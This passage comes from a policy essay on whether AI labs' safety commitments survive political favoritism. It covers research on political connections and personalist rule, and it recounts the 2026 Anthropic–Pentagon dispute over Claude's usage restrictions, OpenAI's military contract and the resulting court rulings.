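Access to the president may be worth more, even in the United States. Brown and Huang (2020), in research summarized by the Cato Institute, studied meetings between company executives and White House officials. From ten days before a meeting to 40 days after it, the company's shares rose about 0.87 percent more than the market would predict. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $870 million. The gain came mainly from meetings with the president and his top aides, and there was no significant gain when a meeting was canceled. Executives might arrange such meetings when they already expect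 good news, so the meetings may not have caused the whole gain. Investors may have expected contracts or friendlier policy, since the gain was plainly too large to reflect only a discount on pollution fines.

### Applying the evidence to AI labs

Most of these studies concern the enforcement of existing law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant, and the EPA can fine a factory, but nobody has that power over most of the promises AI labs have made. When a lab drops a promise to pause training, as several did, *p* is close to zero whether or not the president likes the lab, so political favor can hardly lower it further. The studies are more relevant to binding rules that exist now or may soon.

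California enforces SB 53 itself, so a lab's good relations with Trump should not directly reduce its fines. Federal securities law may matter more, because Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The SEC could bring a case against a public company that misleads investors by saying it follows its safety framework when it does not. Correia's findings apply almost directly here and suggest that a politically connected company would have less to fear from the SEC.

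A politically connected lab would not necessarily have much less to fear from enforcement. In the first section's inequality, a lab facing an indifferent executive broke its promise when connections cut the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 0.2, but it would have kept the promise if that chance had stayed above one third. The air pollution estimate implies a much smaller change. If connections reduced the expected penalty by only 4.4 percent, from 60 to about 57, the lab would still lose more than it gained by breaking the promise.

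The effect could be larger for AI labs. The companies in the air pollution study gave no more than $10,000 to any one candidate, and the candidates were members of Congress, who can only pressure an agency. The Brockmans gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting the president, who appoints the people who run the agencies. Heitz and colleagues ended their sample in 2010 because super PACs made it too hard to connect donors with politicians, so their results can't show the effect of a gift like the Brockmans'. They also caution that they studied only publicly traded companies, and OpenAI is still private.

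The tariff study may be the best guide to how the executive branch can help or hurt a lab. When officials decide which lab wins a contract or may export a model, they are granting or refusing a benefit, and they don't need to prove that anyone broke a law. A favored lab could gain a great deal, though research on the security of property under personalist rule raises doubts about how long such favors last.

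The Chinese companies lost their protection when workers died, because a death is hard to ignore and easy to trace to an employer. If an AI lab skips a test for dangerous capabilities, any resulting harm may not be visible for years, and when it does appear, investigators may struggle to show which model contributed to it. Officials could therefore protect a careless lab for much longer than a Chinese inspector could protect a mine.

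A future AI regulator could leave less room for favoritism. Heitz and colleagues suggest that Congress specify more clearly which violations lead to enforcement and fund the agency over longer periods, so that politicians have less leverage over it. For AI, a law might impose a fixed fine whenever a lab releases a model without completing a required test. Officials would then have little discretion over the penalty, which is where the connected companies gained their advantage. The "no safety, no promotion" laws instead gave officials a career reason not to ignore danger at a friend's company. Those laws depended on a count of deaths, so an AI regulator would need some other measure of failure that labs could not easily hide.

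## Whether the favor of a personal ruler lasts

A lab that donates to the president in 2025 may need his goodwill in 2027 if it refuses a request from the military. By then he may have new advisers, want something else from the lab or be about to leave office. Most research on whether such bargains last is about dictatorships, where one person can sometimes decide alone whether a company keeps its property.

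### Measuring personalist rule

Under personalist rule, one person holds more power than the party, legislature, courts or army. A harsh dictatorship need not be personalist. The Soviet Union after Stalin, for example, had a ruling party that could restrain its leader. Personalist rule can also exist in a country that holds elections, as it did in Venezuela under Hugo Chávez.

One common measure, by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, combines eight yes-or-no questions into a score. *Personalist Property* (2023), a draft study of how dictatorships treat foreign investors, lists them. They ask whether:

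- high office depends on personal loyalty to the leader;
- the leader created a new party after seizing power;
- he controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- that committee is missing or merely approves his decisions;
- he personally controls the security services;
- he promotes officers from his own circle or forces out others;
- he has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself;
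- he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

Other measures are based on the number of government branches that can block a policy, or on experts' ratings of how far the law restrains the executive. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared six measures and found that they often disagree. Most of the correlations between them were around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the measures classify Mao's China inconsistently. A result that appears with only one measure therefore deserves less trust.

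### What a ruler's promise is worth

Suppose a ruler receives 10 a year from a company he has promised to protect, and could gain 50 at once by giving its business to a rival. If he does, the company stops paying. Let *d* be the chance that he is still in power a year later. The future payments are then worth

10 × (d + d² + d³ + …) = 10d / (1 − d)

If *d* is 0.9, they are worth 90, and he keeps his promise. If *d* is 0.5, they are worth 10, so he breaks it and takes the 50. The break-even point is about 0.83. A president with exactly two years left can expect 20 at most, so he also breaks the promise. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a company should care how long a ruler expects to stay in power.

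Institutions can deter a ruler from breaking a promise by making it riskier for him. In a dictatorship with a strong ruling party, members who see the leader rob one of them can threaten to remove him. A personalist ruler has appointed the people who would have to punish him, so he can break the promise at little risk.

A personal ruler may have a parliament, but it probably won't protect a company from him. Wilson and Wright (2017) found that legislatures made property safer in other dictatorships but not in personalist ones, according to *Personalist Property*. A company needs a body that can refuse the ruler, and a parliament full of his clients can't do that.

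### Growth and private investment

Companies that distrust a ruler's promises are likely to invest less, which should slow economic growth. Across 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in dictatorships with stronger institutions and 1.37 percent in personalist dictatorships. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64 percent richer after 50 years than it would otherwise have been.

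Countries that fall under personalist rule may already have had other problems, so Blattman and colleagues compared each country before and after a change of regime. They adjusted for its income in the previous four years and for shocks that hit every country. When a democracy became a personalist dictatorship, its GDP was about 1 percent lower in the first year. They found no such loss when a democracy became a dictatorship with stronger institutions.

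Personalist dictatorships did clearly worse than democracies on only two of the six measures of personalism. The researchers conclude only that if dictatorship harms growth at all, the harm is concentrated in personalist regimes.

The evidence on investment is also mixed. When personalism is measured by how far the ruler has consolidated power, private investment was lower in personalist dictatorships than in other dictatorships, while public investment was about the same. That pattern makes sense if private owners fear that the ruler will seize their property, since public investment doesn't face that risk. But with the measure that counts who can block a policy, the clearest differences were lower school enrollment and higher child mortality. Personalist rulers also seem to face more unrest, and they may make worse decisions because nobody dares to bring them bad news. Both could also slow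 growth, so slow growth is only indirect evidence that these rulers break promises to companies.

### When the ruler leaves

*Personalist Property* tested more directly whether personalist rulers take more property, and found that in general they do not. The study covers dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and counts the years in which a government forced foreign investors to give up their assets. Governments did this in about 6 percent of the years studied, and leaders who were more personalist were not clearly more or less likely to do it.

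One possible reason is that a personalist leader often takes a share of the profits from foreign investment and expects to rule for a long time, so he would lose many years of income if he frightened investors away. In the example above, his *d* is high. Other scholars think personalist rulers have shorter time horizons than other dictators, which would make them more dangerous to investors, but the study found no sign of this while they stayed in office.

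The risk of asset seizure rose after personalist leaders left office. Economic crises can both bring down a leader and push a government to seize assets, so the study looked at 86 exits caused by illness or accident. In the two years after an exit, each standard deviation of the leader's personalism added 10.8 to 15.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a seizure. The chance did not clearly change after less personalist leaders left.

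A party or royal family can usually agree on a successor and stay in power. Single-party regimes survive the leader's death in 96 percent of cases, but personalist regimes in only 78 percent. A personalist ruler's successor also has to win over supporters who have no reason to trust his promises, and he can pay them immediately with seized assets.

In Azerbaijan, the foreign company Fondel ran an aluminum business with the brother of Farhad Aliyev, the economics minister. President Heydar Aliyev, who was not related to the minister, had appointed the minister in 2001. The president died in 2003 and his son succeeded him. In October 2005 the new government jailed the minister and his brother, and Fondel says officials began interfering with its business the same month. Fondel lost investments worth $57 million. The government said Fondel had invested too little, but the timing suggests that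 the company had depended on the minister's protection.

The statistical result calls for caution. Governments seized foreign assets in about 6 percent of the study's 170 country-years that followed a leader's exit, or roughly ten, so a few different decisions by governments could have changed the estimate a good deal. With a second measure of personalism, the main result was no longer statistically significant, although a simpler comparison of leaders above and below the median still showed a gap of 8 to 10 points.

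Even so, the finding means a lab should worry more about what happens after the ruler leaves. A ruler who benefits from a company may treat it well for years, but the company may then suffer under his successor because of that friendship.

### New leaders and new owners

Companies can also change hands without a seizure. Suppose a company is worth 100 to an ordinary owner but 120 to a friend of the president, because the friend can get it contracts and tax breaks. Once the president loses office, the company is worth only 100 to his friend but 120 to a friend of the new president. Both friends gain if the first sells to the second. The first may also sell because he expects worse if he refuses.

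In *Politically Connected Owners*, Betz and Pond (2023) looked for this pattern among the largest companies in up to 87 countries from 2008 to 2018. In an average year, 12.3 percent of the companies gained or lost an owner with at least half the shares. When a new leader took office, that figure was 2.2 percentage points higher. The increase ranged from 1.8 to 4.7 points, depending on the adjustments for country and company traits.

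A crisis might have forced out both the leader and the owners. Betz and Pond therefore used presidential elections, whose dates a government can't easily move, and found an increase of 2.5 points. They also found that companies did not replace their managers more often under a new leader, so the owners probably didn't leave because the businesses were failing.

The study's main weakness is that a change of leader affects a whole country at once. It covers more than 80,000 companies but far fewer changes of leader, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for similarities among companies in the same country.

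They also found that companies changed owners less often in countries where leaders changed frequently. Buyers there may have decided that a friend who would be in office for only a few years wasn't worth much. By the same reasoning, a lab that expects a new president in January 2029 should do less to win the current one's goodwill.

### Allies other than the ruler

Companies can also look for protection elsewhere. In *Secure Property as a Bottom-Up Process*, Markus (2012) describes a threatened company's usual choices as leaving the market or appeasing the attacker, perhaps with money or a share of the company. He argues that it can also resist if it has allies who would lose something if it fell.

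Markus surveyed 516 companies in Russia and Ukraine in 2007. Managers rated 11 threats to their property, including extortion by tax officials and illegal takeovers, from 1 (no threat) to 4 (very high). He then compared companies of similar size, industry, ownership and region. A negative number in this table means that managers felt safer:

| Difference between companies | Threats from officials | Threats from private attackers |
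|---|---|---|
| Gives very significant support to workers and the community | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| Has a foreign investor or creditor | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Is in Ukraine, not Russia | −0.44 | −0.75 |
| Has more faith in informal payments to officials | +0.07 | +0.04 |

The effects in every row except the last are statistically significant. Companies with both kinds of allies reported threats from officials more than half a point lower, a larger difference than the one between the two countries.

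But few companies had such allies. About 7 percent gave very significant support to their communities and just over 3 percent had foreign investors or creditors, so the foreign result depends on fewer than 20 companies. The last row is also weak evidence that bribes fail, because managers would not have admitted to paying them and Markus instead asked whether they thought such payments worked.

His case studies show how allies can help. In 2006 a powerful business group tried to take over Oleyna, a Ukrainian maker of vegetable oil, with help from local officials, who swamped it with lawsuits and investigations. Oleyna called in the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which had lent it money, and their joint press conference led to more than 20 newspaper articles. Its employees wrote to the president, and the company hung banners on the playgrounds it had built, to remind the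 town what it might lose. The prosecutor dropped the case, and the business group gave up.

Yukos, a Russian oil company, had far more prominent allies. Its main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, gave over $50 million a year to charity and knew senior American politicians. Senator John McCain called for an investment blockade of Russia, and an American court ordered a delay in the sale of the company's main asset. Vladimir Putin's government still took Khodorkovsky's 59 percent stake and imprisoned him. Markus concludes that allies help a company against local officials and private attackers, but that it will probably lose a direct fight with the central executive.

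That conclusion is discouraging for an American lab, because the officials it fears most work for the president. But Markus also found that companies felt safer in Ukraine than in Russia, where the law restrained the central executive less. Allies may be more useful where a court can order the executive to stop and expect it to obey.

Allies can also make a safety commitment more credible, which a president's favor cannot do. If employees and customers defend a lab because it refuses to help with mass surveillance, they will probably stop defending it once it agrees to help. Their support therefore raises *R*, the reputation the lab would lose by breaking its promise. A president who likes the lab for its donations won't mind if it drops the safeguard. Investors are less reliable allies than employees and customers. Like Markus's allies, they want the company to survive, and they may decide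 that giving in is the safest way to achieve that.

Wealthy people can also protect one another. *Elites, Financial Networks, and Commitment in Dictatorships* (Derpanopoulos, 2018) considers a businessman who gets less than the ruler promised and may not know whether the ruler cheated him or the economy had a bad year. Punishing the ruler, for instance by moving money abroad, is expensive, so the businessman won't do it unless he knows he was cheated, which his business partners can tell him.

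In one of Derpanopoulos's examples, seven people have money at stake, and one of them, chosen at random, learns the truth and tells his partners. If only two of the seven are partners, an average of about 1.3 people know the truth. If everyone has at least three partners, the average is about 4.4. With more partnerships, the ruler has to worry about more people who can tell cheating from bad luck.

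Derpanopoulos tested this with the Panama Papers, a leak of records on offshore companies. He counted two people as partners if they were linked to the same company, and used the price of insurance against seizure to measure its risk. Among 51 dictatorships from 2002 to 2013, a one-standard-deviation increase in the density of these ties went with a fall in risk of up to half a standard deviation, about the difference between China and the United Arab Emirates. The ties may not have caused the lower risk, since people may be more willing to invest together where they already feel secure.

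AI labs could use the same defense without owning parts of one another. If an official privately tells a lab that every competitor has agreed to drop a safeguard, the lab can ask those competitors whether that is true. But labs that cooperate closely could also resist safety rules together.

### How far this applies to the United States

These studies provide little direct evidence about American companies. The two on personalist rule measure it only in dictatorships. Betz and Pond left out members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, because they expected owners there to depend less on political connections.

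There are good reasons to reject the comparison altogether. An American company can sue if the government takes its property, and judges don't need the president's approval to keep their jobs. States pass and enforce their own laws. The president can't run for a third term, and voters can take Congress away from his party in the meantime. In Indonesia, the share prices of companies connected to Suharto fell when his health worsened, but the share prices of companies connected to Vice President Cheney showed no similar fall when he had heart attacks.

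Trump also does not meet several of the eight criteria for a personalist dictator. He took over an old party instead of creating one, and he does not imprison army officers without trial. Whether high office depends on personal loyalty to him is more debatable.

Research on democracies suggests that a leader can weaken these restraints from within. In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), Frantz, Wright and Andrea Kendall-Taylor argue that elected leaders are more dangerous to democracy when their party exists mainly to further their careers, because its politicians owe their positions to the leader and have little reason to resist him. The Republican Party existed for more than 150 years before Trump led it, so it fits this description only to the extent that he has remade it. The book is also about the survival of democracy rather than the security of property, and a country could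 lose some of its democratic restraints long before companies lost their property.

A lab that seeks the president's favor usually wants something the law gives it little claim to, such as a contract or permission to export a model. It is rarely trying to protect its property. Courts and elections make the lab's buildings and computers much safer than they would be under a personalist ruler, but they do much less to make the president's goodwill last. The comparison with personalist rule is therefore a weak guide to whether a lab's property is safe, but a better guide to whether favors will last.

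### Whether demands grow

If nothing binds a ruler, he can ask for more after a company has paid. Laurent Kabila, who took power in Congo in 1997, demanded large payments from investors who wanted to enter the market, and then more after they had signed contracts. By that logic, labs that have given money and praise should expect further requests.

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He described the idea as making the public partners in the AI revolution and said it "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM,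 but that no legal mechanism existed for doing the same with the labs.

A month later, on July 6, Trump said that technology companies "making tremendous amounts of money" would make "a contribution to the people of our country". He told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, "You know what I'm talking about", but declined to explain what form the contribution might take (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*).

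Part of this fits the prediction. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had both given millions to Trump's super PAC, and Trump still named their companies. A share of a leading lab would also be worth far more than any donation so far. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion at the time, so even 1 percent would be $8.5 billion, or 340 times the Brockmans' gift.

But Trump also named Anthropic, which had given him much less reason to be friendly, so he was not simply asking more of companies that had befriended him. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing opponent of Trump, wanted the public to own half, so people can think the public deserves a share of an AI company's profits without ever having received a favor from it. The proposal also looked partly voluntary, since Tech Times described a fund to which OpenAI would donate shares while Anthropic stayed out. Trump's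 July remarks included no amount, deadline or threat. They show that he wanted more from the industry, but not that earlier gifts had encouraged him to ask.

A public stake in the lab might lower *E*, which the first section defined as the punishment for keeping a promise that the executive dislikes. Markus notes that when a government owns part of a company, its officials have a direct reason to respect the other owners' property. If the government owned 10 percent of an $850 billion lab and punished it in a way that cut its value by a fifth, the government's stake would lose $17 billion in value.

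A government stake in the lab might also lower *p*. Suppose a lab has promised to delay any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and then releases one. If officials force it to withdraw the model, the government's shares lose value. The government would then have a financial reason to ignore the broken promise, the same reason the lab had for breaking it. Holding the shares in a fund that officials could not direct would reduce this problem, though the Treasury would still gain from a higher share price.

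### Whether favor expires

AI companies were preparing for Trump to lose some of his power even before the midterm elections. On October 2, three days after the White House lunch, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome. The labs had already hired people from both parties.

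On November 3, Democrats won the House and the Senate. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January, Democrats will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over its spending and block its nominees.

Trump remains president, however, and can veto any federal law, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. He also still controls the agencies that award contracts and restrict exports. A lab that valued his favor for those reasons lost little on election day. But it lost some protection from everyone else, because a committee chair from the other party has no reason to spare the president's friends.

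Elon Musk, who founded xAI and used to lead Trump's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, may be among the first to find out whether a personal ruler's favor lasts. After the election, Representative Jamie Raskin said he expected at least one committee to investigate the office, according to *US political divisions cloud AI industry outlook* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cited Fox News. Raskin had no specific plan. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois also wanted an investigation but had reservations about aiming it at Musk personally. Investigating Musk's government work would also differ from punishing xAI for his donations.

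Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Investors may have expected stricter rules for the whole industry, so the drop is not necessarily comparable to the fall in connected companies' shares when Suharto was ill. Isolating the value of favor would require checking whether companies connected to the president lost more than similar companies without connections. The leading labs cannot be compared this way because OpenAI was private and Anthropic's shares did not start trading until November 19.

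Some companies can replace a weakened patron quickly. Radauskas (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp shifts as Democrats gain power* that by November 12, Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, was recasting his politics now that Democrats had won Congress. If a company can change sides within days, losing a patron hurts it less than the research on dictatorships suggests, but its next patron has less reason to believe its friendship is sincere.

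The midterms only partly tested whether Trump's favor lasts, because the strongest evidence on when favor expires is about leaders leaving office. The full test will come in January 2029, when Trump's term ends. A new president could cancel contracts and reverse export decisions without Congress, as Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Labs know the date, so they can start courting possible successors early, and Trump has less time left to reward them.

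The election may already affect what labs are willing to promise. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advised AI companies to review their past dealings with the government and prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also told them to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to make sure those commitments matched what they told Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

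A lab that follows this advice might make fewer promises, because investigators could check each one, but that would also make its remaining promises easier to believe. In the last row of the first section's table, the lab broke its promise because the chance of punishment was 0.4, just below the 0.42 needed to deter it. A Congress that the president's friends can't rely on might raise that chance to 0.42, provided that some court or agency acts on what the investigators find.

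## Whether a lab can keep a promise the executive opposes: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the president and the defense secretary publicly punished the company. No other lab has so clearly kept a safety commitment that the executive opposed. Congress played no part in the dispute, though it may eventually make labs' promises easier to believe.

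Because Anthropic sued, much of the dispute is on the record. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which includes a largely undisputed chronology.

### The two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon got Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and attack targets with no human involved.

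Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't switch off a model after delivering it. If an officer had used Claude to track thousands of American protesters, that would have broken the contract, but Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it.

The restrictions did not worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while discussing a new use of Claude, officials asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put similar wording into every AI contract.

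*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) used the administration's name for the Defense Department and gave a separate reason for each restriction. Amodei thought current models were too unreliable to run weapons without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer to work on their reliability.

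His objection to mass surveillance would remain even if the models were perfect. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that permits every lawful use would permit this surveillance.

### The argument against a supplier's veto

DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If that was true, the restrictions would have barely affected the military, and the dispute was mainly about who sets them. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

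The argument behind that phrase is serious. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not the head of a software company. Words like "mass" and "autonomous" are also open to interpretation, so a supplier that can forbid a use may claim the right to decide what the ban covers. Suppose a warship has 40 seconds to stop a swarm of drones, and the fastest defense lets a model choose which to shoot down first. The captain shouldn't have to wonder whether Anthropic would call that autonomous warfare.

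Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

A supplier that declines to sell something has no veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. That offer was of limited use in the short run because, as Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Claude was still the only model running on classified networks, and OpenAI's and xAI's were not ready. But over a year or two, the Pentagon could have replaced Claude without punishing anyone.

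### The punishment

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

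At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

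Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, relying on a four-page memo by Michael that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they lasted, would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, including at least half of its income from defense-related clients. The estimated loss was many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. It is *E* in the first section's inequality, the punishment for keeping a promise the executive dislikes. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

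The estimate came from Anthropic, which was suing, and the worst of what it projected did not happen. Microsoft and Google continued to offer Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the California judge suspended the measures on March 26. The dispute also brought Claude "a flood of new users", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026).

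### OpenAI's contract

On February 27, within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks. It published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added more on March 2. OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores.

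| Subject | Anthropic's restrictions | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful national security uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", subject to the limits below |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | February 28: no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as defined by existing law. March 2: no intentional domestic surveillance |
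| Data bought from companies | Part of Amodei's case for the ban | February 28: not mentioned. March 2: not to be used for "deliberate" tracking |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not direct weapons on its own where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety filters and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

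The weapons clauses differ most. OpenAI's applies only where a rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules. If Pentagon policy required human control for nine kinds of weapon but not a tenth, OpenAI's clause would cover only the nine, while Anthropic's would cover all ten.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change to them would not loosen the limits. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the phrase about human control.

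OpenAI also argues that its models can't power a fully autonomous weapon because they run only in the cloud, and such a weapon would need a model on board. Running only in the cloud would rule out use in a drone that has to fly without a connection, but it is less reassuring about a model in a data center that picks targets and sends them to weapons over a network.

The first version's surveillance terms had the gap that Amodei had described two days earlier, because they relied on laws that let the government buy personal data. The March 2 additions closed much of that gap by naming "commercially acquired" information. They also barred the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, from using OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But because the additions use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate," an analyst searching a purchased database for foreign agents might collect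 the records of thousands of Americans and call it accidental. Everyone can foresee that excuse, so by Schelling's standard it weakens the promise.

Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". An Anthropic spokesperson had also told Fortune (2026) that the supposed compromise the Pentagon offered Anthropic before the deadline included "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". That criticism also fits OpenAI's first surveillance clause fairly well.

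OpenAI's terms are better on enforcement. OpenAI says it can run and update filters that check whether the military is crossing its limits, whereas Anthropic had to trust its customer. OpenAI's promise is narrower than Anthropic's, but if the filters work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation. The public can't check either company's claims because the work is classified.

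### Amodei's memo

Amodei gave his employees a political explanation in a message that he sent on the night of February 27 and The Information published on March 4. According to The Decoder, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump", while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had "donated a lot". He added that Anthropic hadn't given Trump "dictator-style praise", as he said Sam Altman had. He also mentioned the company's support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up the two restrictions.

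The leak came just after Amodei had told investors at a conference that he would try his best to settle the dispute, The Information reported. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologized for the memo's tone. He said he had written it within hours of the announcements by Trump, Hegseth and OpenAI, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that it was out of date. He did not specifically withdraw the claim about donations. Altman, apparently in reply, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, Fortune (2026) reported.

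Amodei was right that the Brockmans had given Trump's super PAC $25 million. But he was in a poor position to know whether that explained the Pentagon's behavior, and he was writing about a competitor on a very bad day. Anthropic had won its security clearance and $200 million agreement without donating. The relationship broke down after Anthropic refused a contract term and argued about it in public, so the refusal is a better explanation than the missing donations, though donations might still have softened the response.

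No lab in good standing with Trump has yet refused the phrase "all lawful purposes". OpenAI accepted it, so its deal doesn't show how the administration would respond to such a refusal. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, opposed the designation of Anthropic and didn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach a deal. If officials had denied Anthropic wording that they gave OpenAI, favoritism would be a likely reason. Checking that would require comparing the drafts sent to Anthropic with OpenAI's whole contract, and OpenAI has published only parts of it.

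### The California ruling

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, technology trade groups and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the case before the appeals court in Washington, D.C., according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

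In California, the judge ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment.

Officials themselves supplied much of the evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge also found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute became public.

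The government then had to prove it would have acted the same way without the public criticism. Its lawyers said a silent refusal would have raised the same doubts about whether Anthropic could be trusted. The judge did not accept this, because the military had worked with the restrictions for two years and praised Claude throughout. Michael's "very close" email also made little sense if he believed the company was a saboteur.

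The evidence didn't support Michael's technical warnings either. He had written that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before use. The law in this case, section 3252 of the military code, concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The judge thought it was meant for covert attacks and didn't cover a supplier that argues openly about a contract.

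She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The judge did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

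### The appeals court's ruling

The appeals court in Washington, which considered a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation, describing the threat to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth should have looked for less intrusive measures first. If Claude didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, he said, the Pentagon could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

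On September 25, the court voted two to one to uphold the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could change the next version before delivering it, so this fear applies even if the company can't reach a model already in use. The majority also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

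Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that it did, but that would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The government maintains that the rulings don't conflict, because they concern different decisions under different laws. In practice, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it on defense work, but it can't stop them from using Claude for anything else as long as the California ruling stands.

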